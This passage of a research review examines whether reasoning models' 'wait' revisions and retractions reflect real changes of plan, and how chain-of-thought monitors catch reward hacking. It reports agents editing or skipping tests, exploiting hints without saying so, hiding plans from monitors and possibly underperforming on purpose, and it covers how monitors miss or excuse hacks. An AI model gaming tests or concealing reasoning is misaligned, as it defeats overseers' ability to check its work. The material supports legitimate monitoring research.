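Amplifying many of the features that promote "wait" quickly produced strings of "wait wait wait", and reversing them made the word disappear. These features may do little beyond producing the word. Amplifying features that suppress "wait" had more varied effects, and could make the model return to its first approach, say it didn't know or bring up irrelevant facts. Steering with one feature made the model wrap up and answer, and steering in the opposite direction made it write "Wait a second, hold on. Is there another possibility?" So the model seems to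 have some features tied to the word and others tied to what it does next, although these examples all come from one problem.

On 100 competition problems, Troitskii and colleagues amplified four of the features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens. The solutions became 21% to 45% longer, but accuracy improved little or not at all. It was 81% without amplification and 84%, 81%, 79% and 61% with each of the four features amplified.

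Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a signal earlier in the text. They averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before a revision, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. They could compute this direction from the original Llama model, which had no reasoning training, as it read the same traces. Adding the direction to the distilled model made it backtrack, but adding it to the original model did not, so fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The direction did not directly raise the probability of "wait", which suggests that it represents something more abstract, though its meaning is unknown. Adding random noise to the activations also made "wait" noticeably more common, so the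 word may partly be a general response to disturbance.

Confidence is a plausible candidate for what drives revision. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter models. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. After each proposal, the researchers inserted "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the model's response. They then took the average activations for high-confidence and low-confidence proposals and subtracted one from the other:

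v_conf = mean(h | high confidence) − mean(h | low confidence)

Subtracting v_conf from the activations just after a proposal raised the probability that the next word would be "wait", "but" or a similar word by 36 to 42 points, while adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points. Adding it continuously from a mid-trace proposal onwards shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by about 2,500.

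Replacing a proposal with a confident-sounding sentence changed the probability of a backtracking word by no more than about 6%, while adding v_conf at full strength cut it by 48–71%. However, inserting an extra confident sentence after the proposal made the models end their reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering did.

Without steering, this confidence signal correlated with whether the model stopped or continued in two models, Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen 3 (0.64). In the third, a distilled R1 model, the correlation was zero, although higher confidence still went with a lower probability of a backtracking word. Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 had gone through reinforcement learning, while the distilled model was only trained to imitate another model's traces. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link. Three models are too few to establish this, but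 if the pattern held, reward would sometimes connect words like "wait" to an internal state instead of only making them more common.

### Doubt inserted into the context

A revision can also start without any internal signal that something is wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four models to state their confidence as a percentage after each step of a mathematics solution. These were ordinary instruction-following models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters, and they had not had the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake in each of 2,017 flawed solutions, and the models' average stated confidence in those mistaken steps was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence distinguished wrong steps from right ones with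 a score between 0.500 and 0.561, where 0.5 is chance.

Theron then cut solutions off after the first mistake and replaced the model's own percentages with either 95% or 10%. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work if the rating was below 50%. For comparison, Theron inserted the same ratings after correct steps. The table gives the share of continuations that contained backtracking language:

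| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, 10%, told to re-examine | Correct step, 10%, told to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 33.9% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.5% | 10.9% | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 | 20.5% | 44.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so with the low rating and the instruction, the models backtracked about as often whether or not there was anything to correct. The revisions did affect the answers. Without the instruction, the models corrected 4 to 23 percentage points more of the flawed solutions when the rating was 10% than when it was 95%. But with the instruction, the low rating reduced the share of Llama's correct solutions that stayed correct from 76% to 53%.

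The words that trigger backtracking don't have to mention doubt. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) looked at models trained on a mixture of straightforward and backtracking solutions. It reports that seemingly irrelevant changes to the first few words of a response, such as whether it began with "Okay", could switch these models from one style to the other.

These results show that text can trigger a revision, but they leave open whether the models can detect their own mistakes. Theron considers three explanations for the flat confidence ratings. A model may be biased towards treating a step as sound because it wrote that step. It may be unable to recognise the error, or it may register the error internally without reflecting it in the percentage it gives.

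Some of Theron's figures suggest that the models did respond to errors. With a rating of 95% and the instruction to re-examine low-rated work, Llama wrote backtracking language after 49.1% of wrong steps and at most 4.5% of correct ones. Phi-4 did so after 17.0% of wrong steps and, again, at most 4.5% of correct ones. Theron doesn't analyse this gap, and the wrong and correct steps came from different solutions. Still, something about the mistakes seems to have affected what both models wrote next, even though their stated confidence barely changed.

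Cheng and colleagues examined traces from the reasoning models Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 that ended in a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with whether they stopped, but their internal confidence signal was still correlated with stopping (0.36 and 0.58). This makes the third explanation more plausible, although the signal predicted when the models would stop, not whether they were right.

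### What a probe can establish

The evidence suggests that some revisions accompany a change in the answer the model favours, some come after its answer has already settled, and some respond to a cue in the text. The proportions seem to depend on how hard the question is for the model, and probably on how it learned to write revisions. None of these studies offers a reliable way to tell from the wording which kind a single "wait" is.

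Even the claim that an answer had "already settled" depends on what probes measure. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. When R1 processes an easy question, its activations may indicate which option best fits the facts before R1 has made anything like a choice. Since R1 usually ends up choosing that option, a probe trained on its final answers would learn to detect this information and appear to have found an early decision. Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on random labels, and it predicted only 28% of answers, about chance. This rules out that the first probe was solving the questions itself, but not that it was picking up information the model had yet to use. Some self-checks with very low True Thinking Scores were examples of such unused information.

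Forced answering helps because the model itself has to turn the information into a letter. But it measures the answer the model would give if interrupted, and an interrupted trace is unlike anything the model normally produces. In the distilled 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the trace, even as the model approached its real answer.

A direction that can induce backtracking may also be a poor predictor of it. The direction that Ward and colleagues used to induce backtracking was active throughout ordinary traces, often with no revision nearby, and some revisions occurred without it. A monitor watching this direction would have raised frequent false alarms. Steering experiments provide better evidence of causation, but they can push activations further than the model ever would. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their results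 do not show how much a model normally relies on the confidence direction.

To train a probe for the coding agent that considers editing the tests, researchers would need many runs labelled by whether the agent went on to edit them, because the task has no lettered answers to predict. They would also have to make sure that the probe wasn't just detecting a difficult bug or a mention of the test file. To support the intention reading, the probe's forecast would have to change before or during the retraction. It would also have to stay accurate on tasks unlike those used to train the probe, and when the agent changes its plan without writing about it.

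## What does a monitor need a revision to be?

A monitor that reads traces usually has only the text, not the model's activations. But its task is narrower than a researcher's, because it only has to predict whether the coding agent will edit the tests, not explain how the network came to write "Wait, that would be cheating". A retraction could help with that prediction even if it had no effect on the agent.

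### Predicting behaviour and describing a computation

Researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately a trace represents the computation that produced the output, from monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour from the material it can read. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues stress that monitorability depends on the reader as well as the model. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't use a trace written in French, even if the trace is perfectly faithful.

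An unfaithful trace can also be useful. Suppose the coding agent leaves the tests alone because it has found the bug, but writes that its reason is that editing them would be cheating. The stated reason is wrong, but a monitor can still use it to predict what the agent will do if agents that have found the bug tend to write it and other agents don't.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that nobody can yet read a network's internal computation as a reasoning process, so there is nothing to compare the trace with. Researchers often add a hint to a question instead, and count the trace as unfaithful if the hint changes the model's answer but the trace doesn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily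 make a trace unfaithful, because the test assumes that a step-by-step narrative could capture the whole computation.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a less demanding standard. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and concludes from its experiments that they might. It suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan.

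The hint experiments are about omissions, which leave a monitor uninformed. A retraction followed by the forbidden action is worse, because the retraction gives the monitor a reason to expect that the model won't take the action.

### The argument for monitoring, premise by premise

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for reading traces. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the paper. Its argument has roughly four premises.

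A model needs to reason in writing to carry out hard misbehaviour. Almost all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can move from a high layer back to a low one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of successive steps therefore has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's servers, would need this much planning.

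They distinguish this necessity from a model's propensity to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Both can help monitoring, but propensity is less dependable because a different training method or awareness of the monitor might change it. Catching the coding agent's misconduct depends on propensity, because editing a test file can take one short command, which the agent could choose without writing anything about it first.

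The second premise is that people can understand the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that training on human text gives models a strong tendency to use words much as people do. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings.

The third premise is that the reasoning reveals the plan. This doesn't follow from the first two, because a model might write out the harmless part of a difficult task and do the incriminating part in its activations. The fourth premise is that training has not taught the model to hide its plans. When developers reward only the final answer, the trace can contain intentions that they would have penalised in the answer, though training can also affect the trace indirectly.

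A monitor can use a trace to raise an alarm or to give an all-clear, and the premises demand different things in the two cases:

| Premise | What has to be true | Does it need the intention reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard misbehaviour needs written reasoning | The model uses the text to do the task | No, but the text as a whole can't be decorative |
| The reasoning is legible | Words keep a stable relation to what the model does | No |
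| The reasoning reveals the plan (alarm) | Stated plans are more common in runs that misbehave | No |
| The reasoning reveals the plan (all-clear) | A plan the model has renounced stays renounced | Yes, wherever nobody has measured how often this holds |
| Training has not taught the model to hide its plans | The relation between text and behaviour still holds | No |

Most of the argument requires only a stable correlation between text and behaviour. The exception is when a monitor treats a retraction as evidence that the danger has passed in unfamiliar conditions. Without a record of how often agents return to plans they have retracted, the monitor has to assume that the retraction reflects a lasting state that controls what the agent does.

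A model trying to copy itself out of a server would have to write down parts of its plan, but it would not have to write a sentence renouncing the plan. If it renounced the plan and then went ahead anyway, it would still need to plan in the text that followed. For hard misbehaviour like this, a monitor can largely ignore the retraction and check the later text for further planning. If there is none, that is better evidence than the retraction that the model has stopped. For easy misbehaviour, such as editing a test file, the absence of further planning is much weaker evidence, because the model may not need to write out a plan.

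In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) builds a similar argument into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would show first that the model can't carry out a dangerous task without its trace, and then that a monitor can detect the reasoning that makes the task possible. The trace can be partly unfaithful, with irrelevant or invented reasoning, as long as the model can't do the dangerous reasoning without the monitor noticing.

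The first part is difficult to test. A model stopped from writing a trace may reason in its answer instead, which would make it look more capable without a trace than it is. Removing all the extra text can make a model look less capable than it is, because some models can use even meaningless filler tokens for extra computation. Models might also underperform on purpose. Schulz adds that any route to catastrophe that doesn't involve readable reasoning needs a separate safety case.

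### How much evidence is a retraction?

Whether a retraction should reassure a monitor depends on how often it appears in runs that hack and in runs that don't. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

LR = P(retraction | hack) / P(retraction | no hack)

To get the odds of a hack after finding a retraction, a monitor multiplies the odds before reading the trace by this ratio. The retraction lowers the odds if the ratio is below 1, raises them if it is above 1, and leaves them unchanged if it is 1.

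Suppose a developer runs the coding agent 1,000 times and finds that it hacked in 200 runs (these numbers are invented). Before reading a trace, the monitor should put the chance of a hack at 20%. The table shows how that estimate changes after the monitor finds a particular kind of passage.

| Passage | Share of hacking runs | Share of honest runs | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hack, given the passage |
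|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction, case A | 5% (10 runs) | 50% (400 runs) | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| Retraction, case B | 30% (60 runs) | 30% (240 runs) | 1 | 20% |
| Retraction, case C | 30% (60 runs) | 10% (80 runs) | 3 | 43% |
| Admission | 40% (80 runs) | 1% (8 runs) | 40 | 91% |

In case A, the retraction is good evidence that the agent will leave the tests alone, whereas in case B it is no evidence of that. All 240 honest runs with a retraction might involve a real change of plan, but the monitor can't tell them apart from the 60 runs in which the agent wrote the same thing and hacked anyway.

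Case C could arise if most honest agents never thought about editing the tests. A retraction would then show that the agent had considered it, which would put the run in a riskier group even if most retractions were sincere. A monitor that treats every retraction as reassuring would become less suspicious in this case when it should become more so.

An admission is a passage in which the agent writes that it will edit the tests, or has done so, and doesn't take it back. Its likelihood ratio is separate from the retraction's, so it can be strong evidence of a hack in both case A and case B. One reason to expect this is that an agent that edits the tests may find it useful to write down which file to change and how, while an honest agent has little use for such a passage. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't hack. In the example, the agent still hacked in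 120 (13%) of the 912 runs without an admission.

Some traces will contain both the case A passage and the admission. If the two appear independently of each other within hacking runs, and within honest ones, their ratios can be multiplied. This gives 0.1 × 40 = 4, which would raise the chance of a hack from 20% to 50%. But if the agent renounces the edit and later writes that it is making it, the later passage is probably the better guide, so a developer would need to measure common sequences of passages as well as single ones.

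### What the monitor can and can't extract

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, extend this reasoning to whole traces. They call the prompt X, the trace Z, the output O and the property of interest Y. Here, Y is whether the agent edited the tests. They define the uplift δ as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

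0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the property Y once the prompt X is known. If the trace adds no information about the property, no monitor can gain anything from reading it.

The actual gain can be much smaller than the bound. If the monitor in case A could see only whether a retraction was present, the mutual information would be about 0.083 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the bound would allow accuracy to rise by up to 41 percentage points. Accuracy would not rise at all, because the chance of a hack is 2.4% with a retraction and 32% without one, so "no hack" is the better guess either way. The retraction would still help decide which runs people should check, since 190 of the 200 hacks are among the 590 runs without one.

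Anwar and colleagues also show that a trace can be informative about the output but not about the property. The information splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The agent might describe its repair of the function in detail without writing anything that indicates whether it will touch the tests. The description would help a reader predict the code it submits, but all the information would be in the second term. So even if a model needs its trace to do a task, the trace may not help a monitor detect the misconduct. An explanation that the model writes after settling on its output can still be informative, so a decorative retraction may be useful to a monitor.

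Real monitors perform worse than the best possible monitor for two reasons. The first is an information gap, where the monitor wrongly predicts what the agent will do after writing a given trace. For example, it might treat a false retraction as genuine and predict an honest repair. The second is elicitation error, where the monitor would fail to recognise the property even if it were shown the output. For example, it might correctly predict code written to pass only the visible tests, but not classify this as reward hacking.

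Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, because these models have little ability to hide reasoning in a code. But even a plain English sentence will produce an information gap if the monitor is wrong about what usually follows it.

In theory, using the agent's own policy to predict its output removes the information gap. For the coding agent, a developer could copy its state just after the retraction, let it continue many times in an isolated environment, and count how often it edits the tests. This would give an estimate of how likely the agent is to edit the tests after this particular retraction, without the developer having to interpret the retraction. But it would take a lot of compute, and the copied environment would have to resemble the real one closely enough for the agent to behave the same way.

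### How researchers measure monitorability

Emmons and colleagues measure two properties that make a trace easier to monitor. Legibility is whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the model's output. They use Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each from 0 to 4. For example, a trace of pure gibberish gets 0 for legibility, and a trace containing a complete proof gets 4 for coverage.

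The researchers applied these scores only to correct answers on difficult tasks. On easy tasks, the trace may be a rationalisation that the model didn't need, and after a wrong answer, a low score could reflect confusion instead of missing text. Five reasoning models averaged 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum score for legibility and 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. To check the scores, they encoded some traces and deleted important steps from others, and the relevant scores fell.

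High scores on both measures don't make a retraction trustworthy. Emmons and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether the trace matches the output, and note that other evaluations must test for models that plan a safe response but produce a harmful one. Coverage also doesn't penalize passages that contradict the final answer. If the coding agent considers editing the tests, decides against it and then edits them anyway, its trace could score 4 on both measures. Emmons and colleagues also describe their measures as a complement to tests against models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

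Guan and colleagues instead test whether a monitor can detect a specific property. They use three kinds of evaluation:

- An intervention evaluation changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- A process evaluation uses problems with only a few known routes to the answer. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find one of these routes in the trace. One physics problem, about the speed of a muon, has three accepted routes.
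- An outcome-property evaluation uses tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and all the tests pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this.

They score monitors by multiplying the true positive rate by the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is how often the monitor flags a run that has the property, and TNR is how often it doesn't flag a run that lacks it. A monitor that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Guan and colleagues prefer this product to accuracy because it doesn't depend on how common the property is, which makes it easier to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

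A monitor that flags every run without a retraction would score 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 in case A. In case B, it would score 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, the same as a monitor that ignored the trace and flagged 70% of runs at random. A monitor that flags only admissions would score 0.40 × 0.99 = 0.396, lower than the first monitor's score in case A.

The admission monitor scores lower, but it might still be the better choice when hacks are rare. Among 10,000 runs with 100 hacks, the retraction monitor in case A would catch 95 hacks and raise 4,950 false alarms, while the admission monitor would catch 40 and raise 99 false alarms. The product of the two rates is suitable for comparing models, but the choice of monitor also depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that many false alarms can be acceptable if the developer can easily have the model try again.

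The score needs adjusting for two of the three kinds of evaluation. In a process evaluation, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to use a valid route, because it may have made an arithmetic mistake. Since there are no clear negatives, Guan and colleagues set TNR to 1, so the score measures only how often the monitor finds a route.

An intervention evaluation can't show which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor gets a full true positive rate score if it flags at least that share, even if it flags the wrong ones. To penalise false alarms, the evaluation combines the true negative rates from the runs with and without the hint.

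Critics who have worked with the released evaluations argue that only the outcome-property ones measure how well misbehaviour can be detected. Intervention evaluations measure how well a model reports what influenced its answer, and process evaluations measure how well it spells out its steps. A model could do both well in ordinary work and still write nothing before it cheats. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour-focused evaluations are especially important. They include neutral ones partly because better-behaved models may misbehave too rarely to measure, and they report correlations that partly support using one kind as a guide to the other.

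The outcome labels can also be wrong. Guan and colleagues found that monitors often flagged a model that had attempted sabotage and failed, and the original labels counted these flags as false alarms. The critics found the opposite problem in coding tasks that were supposed to be impossible. A model sometimes met the code-length limit honestly, and a monitor that correctly found no cheating would be marked wrong.

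Flaky-tools, one of the outcome-property evaluations, fits the distinction between necessity and propensity well. The model can't complete its task because a tool or some vital information is missing, and it misbehaves if it hides this from the user. Lying about the result takes little planning. Flaky-tools was the only outcome-property evaluation in which Guan and colleagues found clear cases of misbehaviour that the trace did not reveal. In the others, the misses they examined seemed to come from wrong labels.

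Guan and colleagues' example of a monitorable trace contains something close to a retraction. Faced with an impossible coding task, the model considers tricking the timer, then writes that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating". (Monkey patching means replacing part of a program, here the clock, while it runs.) They present this as a trace that helps a monitor detect a hack. It helps because it shows that the model was considering the trick at all, as in case C. A monitor that took the objection as a sign that nothing was wrong would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

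### The case against relying on traces

Kambhampati and colleagues oppose using traces for safety monitoring in safety-critical domains until there is better evidence that the text corresponds to internal computation. They accept that a trace may sometimes have a meaning people can interpret, but they say this could be a coincidence, because the training data contained human explanations with a similar form. The correlation between text and computation might then be spurious, and further training on outcomes might remove it. They recommend that a third party verify the model's solutions and decisions instead of the traces.

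Much of their evidence comes from the experiments with small models trained on mazes and search records, which *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports in detail. The main models each trained on 500,000 mazes. Because every step in a search record has an exact meaning, a program could check whether the models' own traces were valid.

A model trained on records that matched their mazes found a correct route for 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of those routes came with a valid trace. A model trained on records swapped between mazes found correct routes for 83.3%, none with a valid trace. The gap in mazes solved was larger for models trained on a looser, cave-like type of maze. On another cave-like type that neither had trained on, the model with mismatched records solved 95.4% and the model with matching records solved 62.1%.

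Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct route, because if it did, every correct route would come with a valid trace. That standard is too strict for a monitor, because a sign can be useful without appearing every time. In the invented example, an admission is useful even though 60% of hacking runs don't contain one. Judging how useful validity is would also require knowing how often wrong routes come with valid traces.

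The experiments with mismatched records revealed a more serious problem. The models' text looked exactly like a search, and their answers were usually right, but anyone who read the text as a search of the maze in question would have been misled. The results may not carry over to models trained on ordinary English, but they show that neither a convincing form nor a good result is evidence that the text means what it seems to mean.

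Many researchers read traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the share was 17 of 27. Human monitors may also be too trusting. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which people who couldn't check a model's answers were more likely to accept wrong ones when they saw a trace or a summary of it than when they saw the answer alone. Retractions could have this effect too, although these participants were not looking for misconduct and a trained monitor might be more suspicious.

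The main reply is that a monitor doesn't need a literal account of the computation to make a prediction. Even a spurious correlation is useful as long as whatever produces it stays the same. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* adds that the best-known examples of unfaithful traces involve hidden reasoning simple enough for a single pass through the network, such as noticing a hint. Those examples are weak evidence about plans that need many successive steps.

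This reply works well for alarms. If a coding agent writes that it is about to edit the tests, a developer can stop it without settling what the sentence means within the network. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves distinguish an agent's tool calls, such as the command that edits the file, from the rest of its text, because tool calls have effects outside the model and other programs must be able to interpret them. A monitor with access to both the text and the tool calls can check whether the agent did what it wrote it would do. The reply is less convincing for all-clears, because a developer who relies on one may never look at what the agent did next.

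### When conditions change

A correlation measured under some conditions may not hold under others. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose search records were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct routes came with valid traces. That share fell to 61.7% on mazes with records of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and to 51.8% at 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. The share of mazes solved also fell, from 67.8% to 35.0% and then 16.2%. A developer who had tested only mazes with shorter records would have badly overestimated how often correct routes on the longer ones came with valid traces.

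Further training can have a similar effect. Reinforcement learning raised the cave-maze model's accuracy on its own type of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other model's traces did not deteriorate this way, so outcome-based training doesn't always weaken the link.

Suppose the developer measured case A on tasks where hidden checks caught most edits to the tests, then used the coding agent on tasks without such checks. The retraction should remain good evidence on the intention reading, but on the token-policy reading the agent might write it just as often and edit the tests anyway, which would turn case A into case B.

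A monitor that still used the old ratio would estimate a 2.4% chance of a hack after each retraction when the true figure was 20%. If it skipped every run with a retraction, it would miss 60 hacks per thousand runs instead of 10. The wording of the retractions wouldn't reveal the change, so the developer would have to inspect the files in at least some of the runs the monitor had cleared.

The developer could avoid relying on either reading by measuring the ratio again under the new conditions, but this requires enough known hacks. If the developer has found only 20 hacks and one contains a retraction, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. If 50% of honest runs contain retractions, a retraction could lower the odds of a hack by anything from a factor of two to a factor of several hundred. For the most serious kinds of misconduct, developers may have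 no real examples and would have to use artificial ones, assuming that retractions have the same relation to behaviour in both.

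## Can a monitor believe a model that admits or renounces reward hacking?

Developers have plenty of real examples of reward hacking, because coding agents often do it during training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) reported how many of an agent's hacks another language model could catch by reading its traces. Later work builds on this study and mostly concerns admissions. Retractions are harder to check but have had much less attention.

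### What OpenAI's monitor caught

The agent was a reasoning model in the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and the most advanced model the company had at the time. In each task, it had to add missing functionality to an unfinished code repository so that all the unit tests (small automatic tests) passed. The agent alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions such as viewing or editing files. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, read these runs during training. Its prompt asked whether the agent had edited tests, skipped them or hard-coded part of the program to pass.

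During training, the agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every task. One used a bug to quit before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Once the researchers knew about these hacks, they could find them with a simple text search, and they scored the monitors against the results. They compared a monitor that read everything with one that read only the agent's actions and final outputs. They also tried a smaller monitor, GPT-4o-mini.

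| Monitor | What it read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Trace, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Trace, actions and outputs | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Reading the trace cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. The precision figures, which give the share of flags that the text search confirmed, are probably too low. The monitors were looking for any kind of hack, so a correct flag on a hack the search didn't cover counted as a mistake. GPT-4o-mini often failed to give a verdict, so it may have struggled more with the long prompt than with recognising hacks.

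The trace helped because the agent wrote openly about its hacks. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that the agent often wrote "Let's hack". A reader could hardly miss that phrase, but might never find a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code.

GPT-4o also flagged hacks that worked only in particular tasks. In one, the agent replaced an entire software library with a dummy version, and in another it copied a reference solution left in the repository by mistake. The researchers had no text search for these hacks, so the 95% covers only two hacks that they already knew about. The monitor had flagged one of those two before they noticed it. Baker and colleagues report finding few coding hacks that the monitor missed, but they describe this as anecdotal.

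In the two published examples of hacks that GPT-4o missed, it had identified the suspicious code but excused it, in one case because the agent had also written some working functionality and in the other because it judged that the skipped tests covered only optional features. If legitimate work alongside a hack can sway a monitor, a sentence renouncing the hack might too.

A second experiment came closer to the coding agent that considers editing the tests. A less advanced agent could edit the test files, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the final code passed all the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one after the researchers undid its edits. The agent soon learned that editing the tests was easier than fixing the code. GPT-4o read only the trace this time, and halfway through training it was catching almost every cheating run,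 because the agent had become more open about hacking as it hacked more, not because the monitor had improved. The reward up to this point depended only on the tests, and the result was very different when it also depended on the monitor's assessment of the trace.

### Hacks that go unmentioned

Baker and colleagues found that their monitors were less effective against simpler hacks, such as a special format or trigger phrase that fools an automatic scorer. Such hacks need little or no written planning.

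Hint experiments mostly test this simpler kind of hack. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a flawed reward function sometimes rewarded a wrong answer, and a model could predict which one from a hint in the question. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which borrowed the setup, reports that the Anthropic study found models can learn to exploit such hints systematically while seldom mentioning them.

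Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a scorer which checks only the final answer can't distinguish a careful derivation from a guess with an invented derivation attached. Both get the same reward, so the scoring doesn't discourage a model from leaving out the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of traces. It examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In the remaining 32% or so, it must have acknowledged the hint in both, so the trace revealed the influence in roughly 88% of cases and the answer in about 33%. The contrast with Anthropic's result may come from training. Anthropic's models had learned through reinforcement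 learning that following hints earned reward, and a model that has learned this thoroughly may no longer need to write about a hint to use it.

### Training a model to admit its hacks

Turpin and colleagues tried to make models mention the hints they used. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test. The seven kinds of hint included a statement that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer and a line of metadata that appears to leak the answer. Every hint pointed to a wrong option.

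Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate edited traces, without using any reward. The researchers first found questions where a hint had changed Llama's answer without Llama mentioning it. They took the reasoning Llama had written for the same questions without the hint, and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it as little as possible to include an admission of following the hint. For a question about a state law on trade with Cuba, Llama's reasoning without the hint had led to option C. In the edited trace, the model notes that its initial response had suggested B, treats this as a reason, and answers B.

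Llama learned from edited traces for only two of the seven hints. Reinforcement learning followed, using all seven, with a reward for choosing the hinted wrong answer and nothing for admitting it. On a small share of questions without hints, the reward went to the right answer. The researchers then counted undetected hacks:

undetected hacks = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − share of those that admit it)

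They compared this model with one that had no preparation before reinforcement learning and one they had first trained to ignore hints. The table gives averages for the five hints that the preparatory training left out.

| Preparation | Hacks admitted, before RL | Hacks admitted, after RL | Undetected hacks, before RL | Undetected hacks, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
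| Trained to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Trained to admit hints | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the hint almost every time, so verbalization fine-tuning made the hacks visible but didn't prevent them. Training the model to ignore hints looked like the best approach until reinforcement learning began, when the model learned to use them for reward and almost never mentioned them. In a separate run, the researchers left three of the hints out of reinforcement learning as well. On those three, the rate of undetected hacks was 15% for the model trained to admit hints and 63% for the unprepared model.

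These hacks are so simple that a model can carry them out without writing anything. Turpin and colleagues warn that the method could backfire with more complicated hacks, because a model that has learned to discuss hacks in its trace may discover some it would otherwise have missed.

### Are trained admissions reports?

Llama almost never admitted to a hack on its own, so Claude had written nearly all the admissions Llama learned from. The token-policy reading therefore describes exactly where these admissions came from, but not whether they were accurate, and their accuracy changed during training.

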